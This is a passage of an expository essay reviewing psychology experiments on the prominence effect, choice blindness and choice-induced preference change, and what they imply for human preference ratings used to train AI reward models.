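Slovic excluded five students whose boundaries depended so heavily on the fixed bundle that the method had failed to capture indifference. Of the other nine, five took the option with more money significantly more often than chance, in 75% to 96% of their choices. One favoured a particular bundle and otherwise always took more money, and another favoured cigarettes. The last two showed no consistent preference, and one of them said he had been choosing at random. Altogether, the students took the option with more money in 141 of 204 choices, or 69%.

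The fourth experiment did not use matching. Slovic asked 11 employees of the Oregon Research Institute, all of whom typed professionally or depended on typists, to imagine hiring one of two typists. He told them to assume that one typist's greater speed exactly offset the other's neater work. Ten chose the neater typist. The employees learned only after choosing that they had to explain their choice. One pointed out that other people would see the quality of the work but would not know how fast the typist had been.

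Some explanations suggested that people had not accepted that the typists were equal, so the experimenter interviewed six more employees and objected whenever someone suggested that one typist was better overall. Five still chose the neater typist, and the sixth refused to choose and suggested tossing a coin. One interviewee first said the neater typist had more imagination. When the experimenter ruled this out, the interviewee argued that readers notice how a page looks and do not care whether it took ten minutes or an hour.

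### The prominence effect

The more important attribute thus seems to count for more when people choose than when they match, which psychologists call the prominence effect. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) develops the idea that the weight people give an attribute depends on the task. On this view, the person with the gift packages values coupons against cash at one rate when matching and at another when choosing, and a reward model trained on choices can learn only the second rate.

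Other kinds of question also produce the effect. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favoured the option with the better main attribute more often when they chose between options, or judged how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or named an equivalent sum of money. Ratings on a scale fell in between. Raters in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project use a six-step scale to judge how much better one answer is than the other, so their judgements may well show the same bias as plain choices.

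### Aid projects and medical treatments

Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, applied Slovic's method to medical aid. One project might treat 100 children and the other an unstated number of adults. Participants filled in the number that made the projects equally attractive. Half of those in the first study filled in a survival rate instead. Participants later had to choose between the projects they had matched.

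In the first study, the researchers analysed answers to the matching task from 940 people on two Swedish campuses, 150 of whom also completed the choice task at least a month later. In the second, 435 Americans did both tasks in one sitting. The researchers encouraged participants who found two projects equally attractive to pick at random, and gave the Americans a random number generator for this.

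Few people seem to have taken the advice to pick at random. When matching, 88% of the Swedes and 95% of the Americans valued male and female patients equally. When the people who valued them equally had to choose, 84% of the Swedes and 82% of the Americans helped the women. The researchers did not record who picked at random, but if random picks split evenly, no more than about 35% of these Americans can have done so.

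| Project favoured | Chosen by people who valued both groups equally (Sweden / US) | Chosen by people who valued this group more, although it now did less good (Sweden / US) |
|---|---|---|
| Children over adults | 82% / 88% | 73% / 83% |
| Women over men | 84% / 82% | 70% / 60% |
| Other patients over smokers and drinkers | 89% / 83% | 69% / 73% |
| Compatriots over foreigners | 94% / 90% | 76% / 73% |
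| Existing over future patients | 100% / 98% | 74% / 82% |
| No side effect over a small risk of a deadly one | 93% / 97% | 59% / 59% |
| Preventing certain death over raising a 30% chance of survival | 77% / 52% | 66% / 37% |

The last column is the stricter test. Someone who equates 100 women with 100 men might still slightly prefer helping women, which a choice between equal numbers would reveal. But someone who needed 150 adults to balance 100 children had already given children extra weight, and most such people still chose the children. For men and women, this test included only ten Swedes and 15 Americans, too few to be informative.

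The effect did not always appear. The Swedes favored preventing certain death, but the Americans did not. The researchers gave another dilemma only to the Swedes, who chose between helping patients whose disease they had supposedly helped to cause and helping patients with an unrelated disease. Participants who valued the two groups equally tended to help the patients they had supposedly harmed, but those who had given these patients extra weight did not.

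Each study also included a choice between two identical projects. The Swedes chose the one they saw first 61% of the time. When the researchers varied the order for the Americans, the split was close to even, but the preference for women, children or compatriots remained.

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, compared 1,217 Swedish adults with 131 members of an international network on health priorities, most of whom had experience setting them. In one scenario, a cancer treatment cost a million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. Participants wrote down the cost that would make a treatment that killed nobody equally attractive. In a second scenario, the riskier treatment for a slipped disc paralysed 2% of patients.

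When participants later chose between treatments they had made equal, 90% of the Swedish public took the safer cancer treatment and 94% the safer disc treatment. The experts did so 81% and 86% of the time. Experience may have slightly weakened this preference for the safer treatment but did not remove it.

Persson and colleagues excluded from these figures anyone who had priced the safer treatment no higher than the riskier one, which left 660 of the 1,217 Swedish adults in the cancer scenario and 844 in the other. The exclusion makes sense because choosing a treatment that is safer and costs no more involves no trade-off. But the results describe only people who priced the safer treatment higher. They also do not show how much more these people would have paid before switching to the riskier treatment, and the effect might be weaker if neither treatment were completely safe.

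### Why choosing and matching disagree

Slovic thought that people favour the main dimension because this is easy to justify to themselves and others. The typists' explanations fit this account. Erlandsson and colleagues similarly suggest that people in their dilemmas value men and women equally when matching because any other answer would look bad, and that when a forced choice rules out neutrality, people take the option they find easiest to defend. The researchers call this speculative, and neither they nor Slovic varied how much participants had to justify themselves.

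*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the main attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. Three studies supported this explanation, which does not depend on justification. It could also account for Slovic's smokers, who made choices in both sessions but were looking for the point of equality in the first. Raters who have to say which answer is better are trying to tell the answers apart.

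Another possible explanation, which Erlandsson and colleagues raise, is that the matching was wrong. Suppose someone thinks that treating 100 existing patients is as good as treating 300 future ones. When asked to fill in the number of future patients, they start from the 100 on the page, adjust upwards and stop too soon, at 200. If they later choose the existing patients over the 200 future ones, they are following their values, and only the matching was mistaken.

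Such mistakes seem to have been common in their data. 67 of the Americans gave matches that valued adults above children, for example by equating 50 adults with 100 children. When they had to choose between the projects they had matched, 66 chose the children, so most of them had probably misunderstood the matching task.

The typist result is harder to explain as a matching error because the participants never matched anything, but Slovic asked only 17 people, and some of them kept disputing that the typists were equal. Matching errors probably inflate the percentages but don't explain the whole effect. If the error lies in matching, a forced choice shows what the rater values, and an AI company is right to train on it. But if choosing makes raters give more weight to whatever seems most important, forced choices overstate how much they care about it.

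### Why adding raters does not help

A common remedy for unreliable ratings is to collect more of them. This works when raters err independently and in different directions, for example when some habitually favour longer answers and equally many favour shorter ones.

Their errors do not cancel out when most of them share a tie-breaking cue. Suppose each rater has a 78% chance of taking the longer answer in a tied pair, borrowing the figure from Slovic's second experiment. The standard error of the share that favours longer answers, after $n$ independent ratings, is

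$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{n}}$$

or about 4 percentage points for 100 ratings and 0.4 for 10,000. More ratings make the estimate more precise, but it settles at 78% and not at the 50% that would indicate a tie.

Taking the majority verdict strengthens the bias toward longer answers. With three raters per pair, the longer answer wins 88% of the time, and with five it wins 93%. The bias also makes raters look more reliable, since two of them will agree on 66% of tied pairs, compared with 50% if they chose at random. A company that kept only the raters who agreed most with their colleagues could therefore select for the bias.

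The effect on a chatbot's reward depends partly on how many pairs are tied. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people can declare a tie between two models' answers. For the median pair of models, 11.4% of votes were ties, and the share rose to 21.1% when the models were closely matched. If those voters had to pick a winner, a shared habit for breaking ties would matter most when comparing models of similar quality.

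### From typists to chatbots

There seems to be no published experiment in which raters matched two chatbot answers in overall value and then had to choose between them, so applying the prominence effect to AI training is an inference. Slovic's options had only two dimensions, both clearly labelled, whereas chatbot answers differ in many ways. Raters who disagree about what matters most will lean in different directions, and some of the bias will cancel out.

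Instructions can make them agree, however. Wang and colleagues told HelpSteer3 raters that if both answers were correct and followed the user's instructions, a significantly clearer or better formatted one counted as better. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers were otherwise tied, and could also declare a tie. Both rules are sensible, but they let presentation decide many verdicts on easy questions, where both answers are usually correct.

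The closest evidence from AI ratings comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed the PRISM dataset. In that dataset, 1,396 people stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then scored 29,347 chatbot responses. The scores were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, as with the researchers' text-based measures of the qualities it had asked about.

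PRISM participants scored each response separately, and their scores for responses to the same prompt typically spanned 52 points out of 100. Many of the comparisons were therefore not close, so the results do not show how people break ties. Participants also differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, which suggests that any rating habit is only partly shared.

If the prominence effect carries over, a chatbot would learn to overvalue something raters care about, rather than learn an irrelevant cue such as position. PRISM participants rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100 on average and creativity at 70. When the advantages and disadvantages of a drier, more factual answer and a livelier one cancel out, forced choices might therefore favour the factual one more than the raters' own trade-offs would justify.

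Slovic gave an example from industry of what can happen when people put the most defensible goal first. More than 12,000 firms had adopted a programme called "Zero Defects", which urged employees to do every job right the first time. Quality rose, but productivity fell, and firms missed deadlines and scrapped more goods. Many dropped the programme.

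## Choice blindness: when raters defend an answer they did not give

NVIDIA asks its raters to justify their verdicts, and a reason that fits the answer may seem to confirm that the rater preferred it. Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with identical stockings gives grounds for doubt, but it showed only that position swayed the shoppers as a group, not which individuals it swayed. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden later found a way to test individuals. They let people choose between two options, secretly gave them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Many people raise no objection and explain what they like about it. The researchers named this choice blindness.

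### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table so the participant could pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

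Excluding two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at once. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who said afterwards that something had been wrong and could point to a swapped face. Participants with unlimited time noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but even with the less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27% at once.

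For half of the participants, the swapped faces were ones that independent judges had rated fairly similar (5.7 out of 10 on average), and for the other half they were less similar (3.4). The two groups noticed about the same number of swaps.

The reasons people gave for choices they had not made were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons they gave for their real choices. Some reasons named a feature that only the substituted face had. Others could only refer to the original choice. For example, one participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues also described the experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them thought they would spot such a swap.

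The researchers suggested that people may also invent their reasons for ordinary choices, since participants gave such similar reasons for choices they had made and choices they hadn't. This is hard to test because when someone is holding the photo they really chose, a remembered reason and an invented one will both fit it.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Participants had chosen between strangers' faces, and nothing depended on their choice, so the Lund group repeated the experiment with groceries. For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues ran a tasting stand in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. An experimenter turned the jars upside down when putting them back, so shoppers who went to taste their favourite again got the other product.

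Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps at once, for both jam and tea. They said at the end that they had noticed another 6–7%, and in about 12% of cases they remarked that the sample was somehow different, perhaps stronger or sweeter, without realising it was the other product. Together, these responses covered about a third of the swaps. Shoppers noticed more swaps between the least similar products than between the most similar, but even with cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than a fifth at once and fewer than half by any measure.

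These shoppers rated each sample out of ten. Some had no preference and gave both samples the same rating, so the researchers asked them to think again and pick one. The published results do not separate these forced picks from the other choices. Shoppers who noticed a jam swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed it, but the same was not true of tea.

People seem to notice a swap more often when it concerns their opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey on moral principles and on dilemmas in the news, then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Participants did not comment on most of the reversals, 69% missed at least one of the two, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. By a later count, people noticed between 33% and 50% of the reversals at once, compared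 with 13% for faces. They may hold moral opinions more firmly than views on a stranger's face, or a written statement may be easier to check.

Small changes in the material also affect how often people notice a swap. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found that students noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones, although the pairs were about equally similar. No single detection rate therefore applies to all choices, and the rate for chatbot answers must be measured separately.

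### Swapped AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in 50 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read 20 short contexts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and, for each, chose the better of two AI responses shown side by side. Ten of the choices were each followed by a new page, where participants had to justify choosing the response labeled as their selection. On four of those ten pages, the labeled response was actually the one they had rejected.

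Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 182 (91%, 95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%) went undetected. That interval treats the swaps as independent, but each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps, and the other 11 objected to fewer than half of theirs (18 of 44).

One question asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose the response that said the name may come from the planet Venus. The participant then saw the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

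Two AI language models independently judged whether each justification showed that the participant had detected the swap. They counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response on the page was not the one they had selected. Participants who only criticised the response counted as having missed the swap. The two models agreed in every case, which shows that the rule was easy to apply, but it may have missed participants who noticed the swap without saying so.

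Further AI models, with manual checks, then worked out which response each justification described:

| Content of the justification | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objection | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Details of the response the person had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Details of the swapped response | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
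| Nothing specific to either response | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

People clearly defended an answer they had rejected in only the 42 justifications in the third row. The 71 vague ones could have come from people who had accepted the swap, had not read the page, or were in a hurry to finish.

Wu treats the 69 justifications that described the original response as a sign of implicit memory in people who could not explicitly identify the swap. But some participants may have typed a reason they already had in mind without rereading the page. They would have missed the swap while giving a genuine reason for their real choice. Others may have noticed the swap and explained their real choice anyway. In a similar experiment with photographs, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, counted any clear reference to the original choice as a report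 of the swap. The same rule would raise the detection rate in Wu's experiment from 9% to as much as 43.5%.

### What a missed swap means for the data

The swaps in this experiment did not corrupt any training labels, because participants clicked on a response before the swap took place. A company training on the clicks would still have the response that each participant selected. The experiment therefore does not support Wu's argument that it makes no practical difference whether people fail to notice a swap or notice it and keep quiet, because both produce the same corrupted training signal. Wu's reward-model experiments, in which the labels were reversed, address a separate problem.

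Missed swaps would matter more if a company relied on raters to catch mistakes in its records. Wu describes one such mistake, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after the dataset's release. A project that showed raters their recorded choices and waited for complaints might not find such a bug quickly. If a project trained on raters' written reasons, some of those reasons could praise the wrong response.

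Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance, so many of the pairs may have been close. But Wu selected the 300 pairs using limits on length and a minimum difference in wording, not because the two responses were equally good. Participants also did not say how strongly they preferred one response, so we cannot tell whether they missed more swaps on tied pairs.

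Even if they did, a missed swap would be a poor test for indifference. Suppose that 30% of the pairs were tied and that people missed every swap on those pairs. To reach 91% overall, they would also have to miss about 87% of swaps on pairs where they did have a preference. A missed swap would then raise the probability that the pair was tied only from 30% to 33%:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.91} \approx 0.33$$

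On the same assumptions, an objection would be more informative because it would show that the person had a preference. However, people objected to fewer than one swap in ten.

The swap was also hard to spot because the justification page showed only one response, without its original "A" or "B" label, and participants could not go back to compare it with the other. Wu acknowledges that professional rating platforms often keep both responses on screen. Raters who can see both may object more often, but the 91% figure cannot be used to estimate how much more.

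### Forgetting

People may miss a swap because they have forgotten which option they chose. In the original experiment, the chosen face was out of sight for about two seconds. Johansson and colleagues considered whether participants had failed to take in the faces properly, forgotten them, or overwritten the memory when they saw the second face. They thought these explanations were possible but hard to reconcile with theories in which people compare the result of an action with what they intended.

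For AI training, forgetting is a fairly harmless explanation. A rater could read two answers carefully, prefer the clearer one for good reasons, and a moment later forget which one it was, but the click would still record a real preference. Forgetting seems especially plausible in Wu's experiment, where people read 20 contexts and 40 unfamiliar responses, many of which probably resembled each other.

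### Noticing without saying so

The Lund researchers rejected the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but said nothing. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment had confirmed that people were not just afraid to speak up. In the jam study, Hall and colleagues argued that nobody should feel awkward about saying that a second taste seems different. They also pointed out that they had explained the trick before asking whether people had noticed it, which should encourage people to claim that they had. Many participants also seemed truly astonished.

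In Hall and colleagues' own study, shoppers who expected to receive their chosen tea as a gift had more reason to care, but they detected only 20% of the tea swaps, compared with 46% for shoppers who expected no gift. There was no such difference for jam. Hall and colleagues acknowledged that a gift may make people less willing to complain, but they thought it more likely that the shoppers without a gift had reported too many swaps.

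In other experiments, people reported swaps far more often when asked afterwards than at the time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people in Singapore type their reasons for choosing between faces. In these reasons, they reported only 17% of the swaps, and 12 people reported at least one. When a questionnaire then asked about problems with the task, another 12 described the swaps, bringing the total to 75% of participants. Some may have worked it out only when asked. But seven of the 12 who had reported a swap at the time didn't comment on a later one, although they already knew that swaps could happen.

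Grassi and colleagues tried to separate noticing a swap from reporting it. They tested 64 people on a computer, 41 with colour photographs of various subjects and 23 with black-and-white photographs of women's faces. Each person made 30 choices, and the researchers swapped eight of them. The picture stayed on screen for five seconds while an eye tracker measured the participant's pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. The participant then explained the choice. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

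During the task, participants reported 56% of the swaps with colour photographs and 60% with faces. Of the swaps they had not reported, they later picked out 83% with colour photographs but only 29% with faces. Altogether they identified 135 of the 206 unreported swaps. Grassi and colleagues count these 135 as covert detections, swaps that people noticed but did not mention.

The pupil measurements support this view. On average, pupils were wider after a swap than after an ordinary choice, even when the participant did not mention the swap. But mental effort can also widen pupils, so pupil size cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers in an earlier eye-tracking study attributed a similar result to effort in people who were unaware of the swap.

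The memory test can also count people as having covertly detected a swap when they noticed nothing at the time. Someone who learns about the swaps afterwards may look at a pair, remember which picture they had to explain, and realise that they would never have chosen it. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences may have affected the results. For faces, 44 of the 124 pairs that participants picked out had not been swapped. The case for covert detection is therefore strong for the colour photographs but much weaker for faces, which the original experiment used.

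Participants' accounts suggest why some did not report the swaps. Of the ten people who never reported a swap of colour photographs, nine said they had thought being shown the wrong picture was part of the experiment. Several who reported only some of the swaps had at first suspected they had pressed the wrong key.

Others seem not to have minded. One participant called the choice "a 50:50 decision" while explaining the wrong picture, and later correctly identified the swap. In both experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice, but confidence had little or no effect on whether they could identify it afterwards. Indifferent people, such as a rater content with either basil answer, may therefore notice a swap as often as anyone else but see little reason to report it.

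### Trusting the experimenter

People who see the wrong picture have to decide whether they or the experimenter made the mistake. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested whether this judgment affects what people report. They gave 77 students a face-choice task and interrupted some of the sessions with a fake Windows error, which an actor playing a researcher came to fix. He was self-assured with some students and admitted to others that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked a button to say they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error.

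By the last swap, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Two further experiments produced the same brief effect without an interruption. In one, the actor posed as a fellow participant and talked about the laboratory's reputation in the waiting room. In the other, 442 people on Prolific read a welcome message that made the research team sound either experienced or inexperienced. In both, people who expected less of the researchers reported more of the first swaps but no more of the later ones.

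People who had reason to doubt the researchers also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened (3.9% against 2.4% in the Prolific experiment). Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap makes people vaguely sense that something is wrong, and that they speak up only when this sense is strong enough. In their account, doubts about the researchers lower the threshold, so people report more real swaps and raise more false alarms. But trust cannot be the whole explanation, since even people who had reason to doubt the researchers did not report most swaps.

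All of these explanations could apply to Wu's participants. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Including the 11 who had objected, 40% of participants had some awareness of it. Wu accepted only people whose earlier work on Prolific had an approval rate of at least 95%, and workers protecting such a record may hesitate to tell a client that the website is broken. Raters employed by a company may have the same concern, or they may know whom to tell and report faults readily.

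### What written reasons can confirm

People can give a convincing reason for an option they rejected, whether they overlook the swap or politely ignore it. In the colour-photograph experiment, ten people never reported a swap, but all ten said afterwards that they had noticed the swaps, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong pictures. Some people therefore knowingly invent reasons so that they can get on with the task.

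When people in Wu's experiment did not notice that their answer had been swapped, the justifications they wrote did not differ from ordinary ones in length or writing time. A quality check that rejected short or hasty explanations would therefore not have caught them.

The content of a justification is more useful. Excluding the explicit objections, 111 of Wu's justifications fitted only one of the two responses, and 69 of these (62%) fitted the response the person had actually chosen. If a rater's reason describes the rejected answer, there has probably been an error, perhaps a misplaced click or a software fault, and the company could ask the rater to look again.

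A reason that fits the recorded answer is weaker evidence, because the rater can take it from the answer on the screen. It shows only that the answer has some merit, and in a close pair both answers usually do. A rater who had no preference between the basil answers and clicked left could truthfully write that the left answer explains light, watering and picking clearly, even if the same reason fits the right answer just as well.

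## Whether an arbitrary choice becomes a lasting preference

A rater who clicks on the left basil answer without preferring it may later like it more than the other. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change, in which people like an option more because they chose it, or less because they rejected it. If this happens to raters, one arbitrary click could influence later ones.

Two theories predict that choosing an option makes people like it more. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they give up an attractive option for one with flaws, and they ease the discomfort by thinking more highly of what they chose. According to self-perception theory, people who are unsure of their tastes infer them from their own behaviour, just as they would infer a stranger's. Someone who remembers ordering the fish twice may conclude that they like fish.

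### Rate, choose, rate again

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the usual test, the free-choice method, in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, such as household goods, choose between two they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. Over the next fifty years, dozens of studies found that ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Researchers called this the spread and took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

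In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that a spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose 100 people each give two posters 6 out of 10. Forty actually like the first poster more by one point, forty like the second more by one point, and twenty like both equally. Those with a preference choose the poster they like better 80% of the time. When everyone rates the posters again, the ratings are just as imprecise, but on average they match how much people actually like the posters.

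- 64 people choose the poster they like better and, on average, now rate it one point above the other.
- 16 people choose the poster they like less and, on average, now rate it one point below the other.
- The 20 people without a preference pick at random and, on average, still rate the posters equally.

The average spread is

$$\frac{64 \times 1 + 16 \times (-1) + 20 \times 0}{100} = 0.48$$

The chosen poster's rating seems to have risen by almost half a point relative to the other poster's, although nobody changed their mind. The choice only revealed preferences that the first ratings had not captured.

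The twenty indifferent people add nothing to this false spread. If researchers could study only such people, any spread would be real, but equal ratings are not enough to identify them.

Some researchers compared choosers with a control group that rated the items twice without choosing. This did not solve the problem, because they left out the choosers, usually about a quarter, who had gone against their own first rating. That removed many of the people whose ratings would have moved the other way.

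The same mistake can affect studies that measure choices instead of ratings. In one experiment, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third. Only 37% took the rejected sticker. The researchers expected 50% if nothing had changed, so they concluded that rejecting the sticker had made it less attractive. Chen and Risen pointed out that a child who prefers the chosen sticker (A) to the rejected one (B) must rank them with the third (C) as ABC, ACB or CAB. B beats C in only one of these orders, so even if nothing had changed, the share of children taking the rejected sticker should be closer to a third.

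They then measured the false spread directly. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints, and later ranked them again. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. In the group that chose first, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. In the other group, the prints moved apart by an average of 1.75 places before the students had made a choice or knew they would have to make one. This difference was not statistically significant.

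These students had made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they chose. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Choosing may have increased the spread, but the spread was about half as large even among students who had not yet chosen.

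### A faulty proof of a real problem

Chen and Risen also tried to prove mathematically that the free-choice method always produces a positive spread, as long as ratings are imprecise and both ratings and choices partly follow preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found an error in the proof. It assumes that if people rate two items a certain distance apart, their second ratings will on average be the same distance apart. But a large gap is often partly due to chance, and then it tends to shrink in the second ratings.

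In one of Alós-Ferrer and Shi's examples, true values run from 1 to 4 and a rating can miss the true value by one point. Someone who rates two items 0 and 5 must value them at 1 and 4, so their second ratings will be three points apart on average. If this person chooses the item they prefer, the spread is minus two, because the gap between the ratings shrinks from five points to an average of three. Alós-Ferrer and Shi built a full counterexample that meets all of the original assumptions but has a negative average spread.

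Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the method is flawed, but argue that the older experiments remain informative. If those experiments had measured only an artefact, some should have found negative spreads, unless journals did not publish such results. This argument is weakest for pairs whose first ratings are equal, which matter most here. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the false spread is always positive for these pairs, provided that some people who rate two options equally do prefer one. Studies of cognitive dissonance typically used pairs with equal or nearly equal ratings.

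In simulations, the artefact can closely resemble the real effect. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments with 80 items each, using participants whose preferences were fixed. Choices between items with equal ratings produced a clear spread, while choices between a liked and a disliked item produced almost none. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts this pattern too, because an easy choice should cause little discomfort.

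The simulated spread shrank as choices became more random. The artefact disappears when choices are unrelated to existing preferences, because such choices give no information about those preferences. Researchers can therefore avoid the artefact by making participants' choices arbitrary, or correct for it by subtracting the spread found in people who choose only after the second rating.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies that used such corrections, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which psychologists would call small to medium. They found no evidence that selective publication explained the effect. Izuma and Murayama had earlier estimated 0.26 from four corrected studies, compared with 0.61 in a review of older work. Choosing seems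 to change preferences, but less than psychologists once thought. We can't infer from an average over such different designs how strongly an arbitrary choice affects people.

### Choosing without seeing the options

*I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) provides the most direct evidence on arbitrary choices. Participants rated 240 computer-generated faces from 1 to 8. The researchers then told them that two faces would flash too briefly to see, and asked them to choose the one they preferred by intuition. In fact, the screen flashed two copies of an unrelated face for a hundredth of a second. After participants pressed left or right, two other faces appeared, with a frame around the one they had supposedly chosen.

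In about 70% of the trials, the participant had rated the two faces equally. In the rest, the researchers put the higher-rated face on the side the participant had picked, which probably made the story more believable. They left those trials out of the analysis.

Ratings of the "chosen" faces rose afterwards, while ratings of the rejected faces did not change significantly. The choices could not have reflected an existing preference, because participants picked a side before either face appeared.

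The effect depended on the question participants were asked. When Nakamura and Kawabata asked another group to choose the face they liked less, ratings of neither face changed. A third group chose the face they preferred in some trials and the rounder face in others, and ratings rose only for the faces chosen as preferred. In the earlier experiment with holiday destinations on which this one was modelled, ratings did not rise for options that participants believed a computer had chosen for them. A choice seems to raise ratings only when people think it expressed their own taste.

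Before a fourth group rated the faces again, the researchers told them that their choices had been random, explained the trick with a diagram, and made sure everyone understood it. Ratings of the "chosen" faces still rose, which is hard to explain if people deliberately match their ratings to their choices. But the chosen faces' advantage over the rejected ones was not quite statistically significant, and the experiment had no uninformed group for comparison. Each of the four experiments also had only 20 to 22 participants.

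If the result carries over to AI ratings, the timing of instructions could matter. A rater who has to pick the "better" answer may take the pick as a sign of their own taste. Telling the rater beforehand that some picks will be arbitrary might prevent this, but saying so afterwards may be too late.

### Believing one has chosen

Researchers can also test whether people come to like what they think they chose by swapping their choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 40 people. Each person made 15 choices and explained six of them, three of which the researchers had swapped. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They then rated both faces in each of the six pairs and chose again from all 15 pairs, this time with no swaps.

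When there had been no swap, people chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice 57% of the time overall, and 44% of the time when they had not noticed the swap. Part of the gap between noticed and unnoticed swaps may exist because people with weak preferences are less likely to object. But the 57% figure includes every swap, noticed or not, so this cannot explain the overall drop from 93%.

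Extra viewing time alone was not enough to explain why the rejected face became more popular. Johansson and colleagues tested this with another 40 people. Half went through the swapping procedure without the ratings, and after a swap they returned to their original choice 62% of the time. The other half were openly given the rejected face to look at for ten seconds, and they returned to their original choice 78% of the time.

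Some participants may have noticed the swap, kept quiet, and later chosen the face they had originally rejected to stay consistent. Johansson and colleagues considered this very unlikely, but later evidence that some participants detect swaps without reporting them makes it harder to dismiss.

Taya and colleagues also objected that participants in the Lund experiments rated the supposedly chosen face first, immediately after explaining the choice. Anyone who wanted to save effort could give that face the higher rating, and might repeat the rating later. In Taya and colleagues' experiment in Singapore, participants rated the faces one at a time, in random order, about six minutes after choosing. Twenty-five of the 32 participants rated them again online about two weeks later.

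The table gives the average gap between the ratings of the originally chosen and the rejected face, in standard deviations, for these 25 people.

| What participants did after choosing | After about six minutes | After about two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Went on to the next pair | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their choice while seeing the chosen face | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained their choice while seeing the rejected face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

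After six minutes, a swap had weakened people's preference for the face they originally chose, although on average they still preferred it. Explaining a real choice had strengthened the preference. Both effects had disappeared by the second session.

The increase after a real explanation is relevant to projects such as HelpSteer3, whose raters must justify every judgment, because writing the justification may strengthen a slight preference. Even a change that fades within two weeks can matter, since a rater may compare hundreds of pairs in that time.

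There is better evidence for a change in preference that lasts minutes than for one that lasts years. In one study of holiday destinations, people still rated their chosen destinations higher after three years. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result because the comparison choices took place three years after the others, when people may have been choosing more or less consistently. The study also did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at the later date.

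### A null result with paid lotteries

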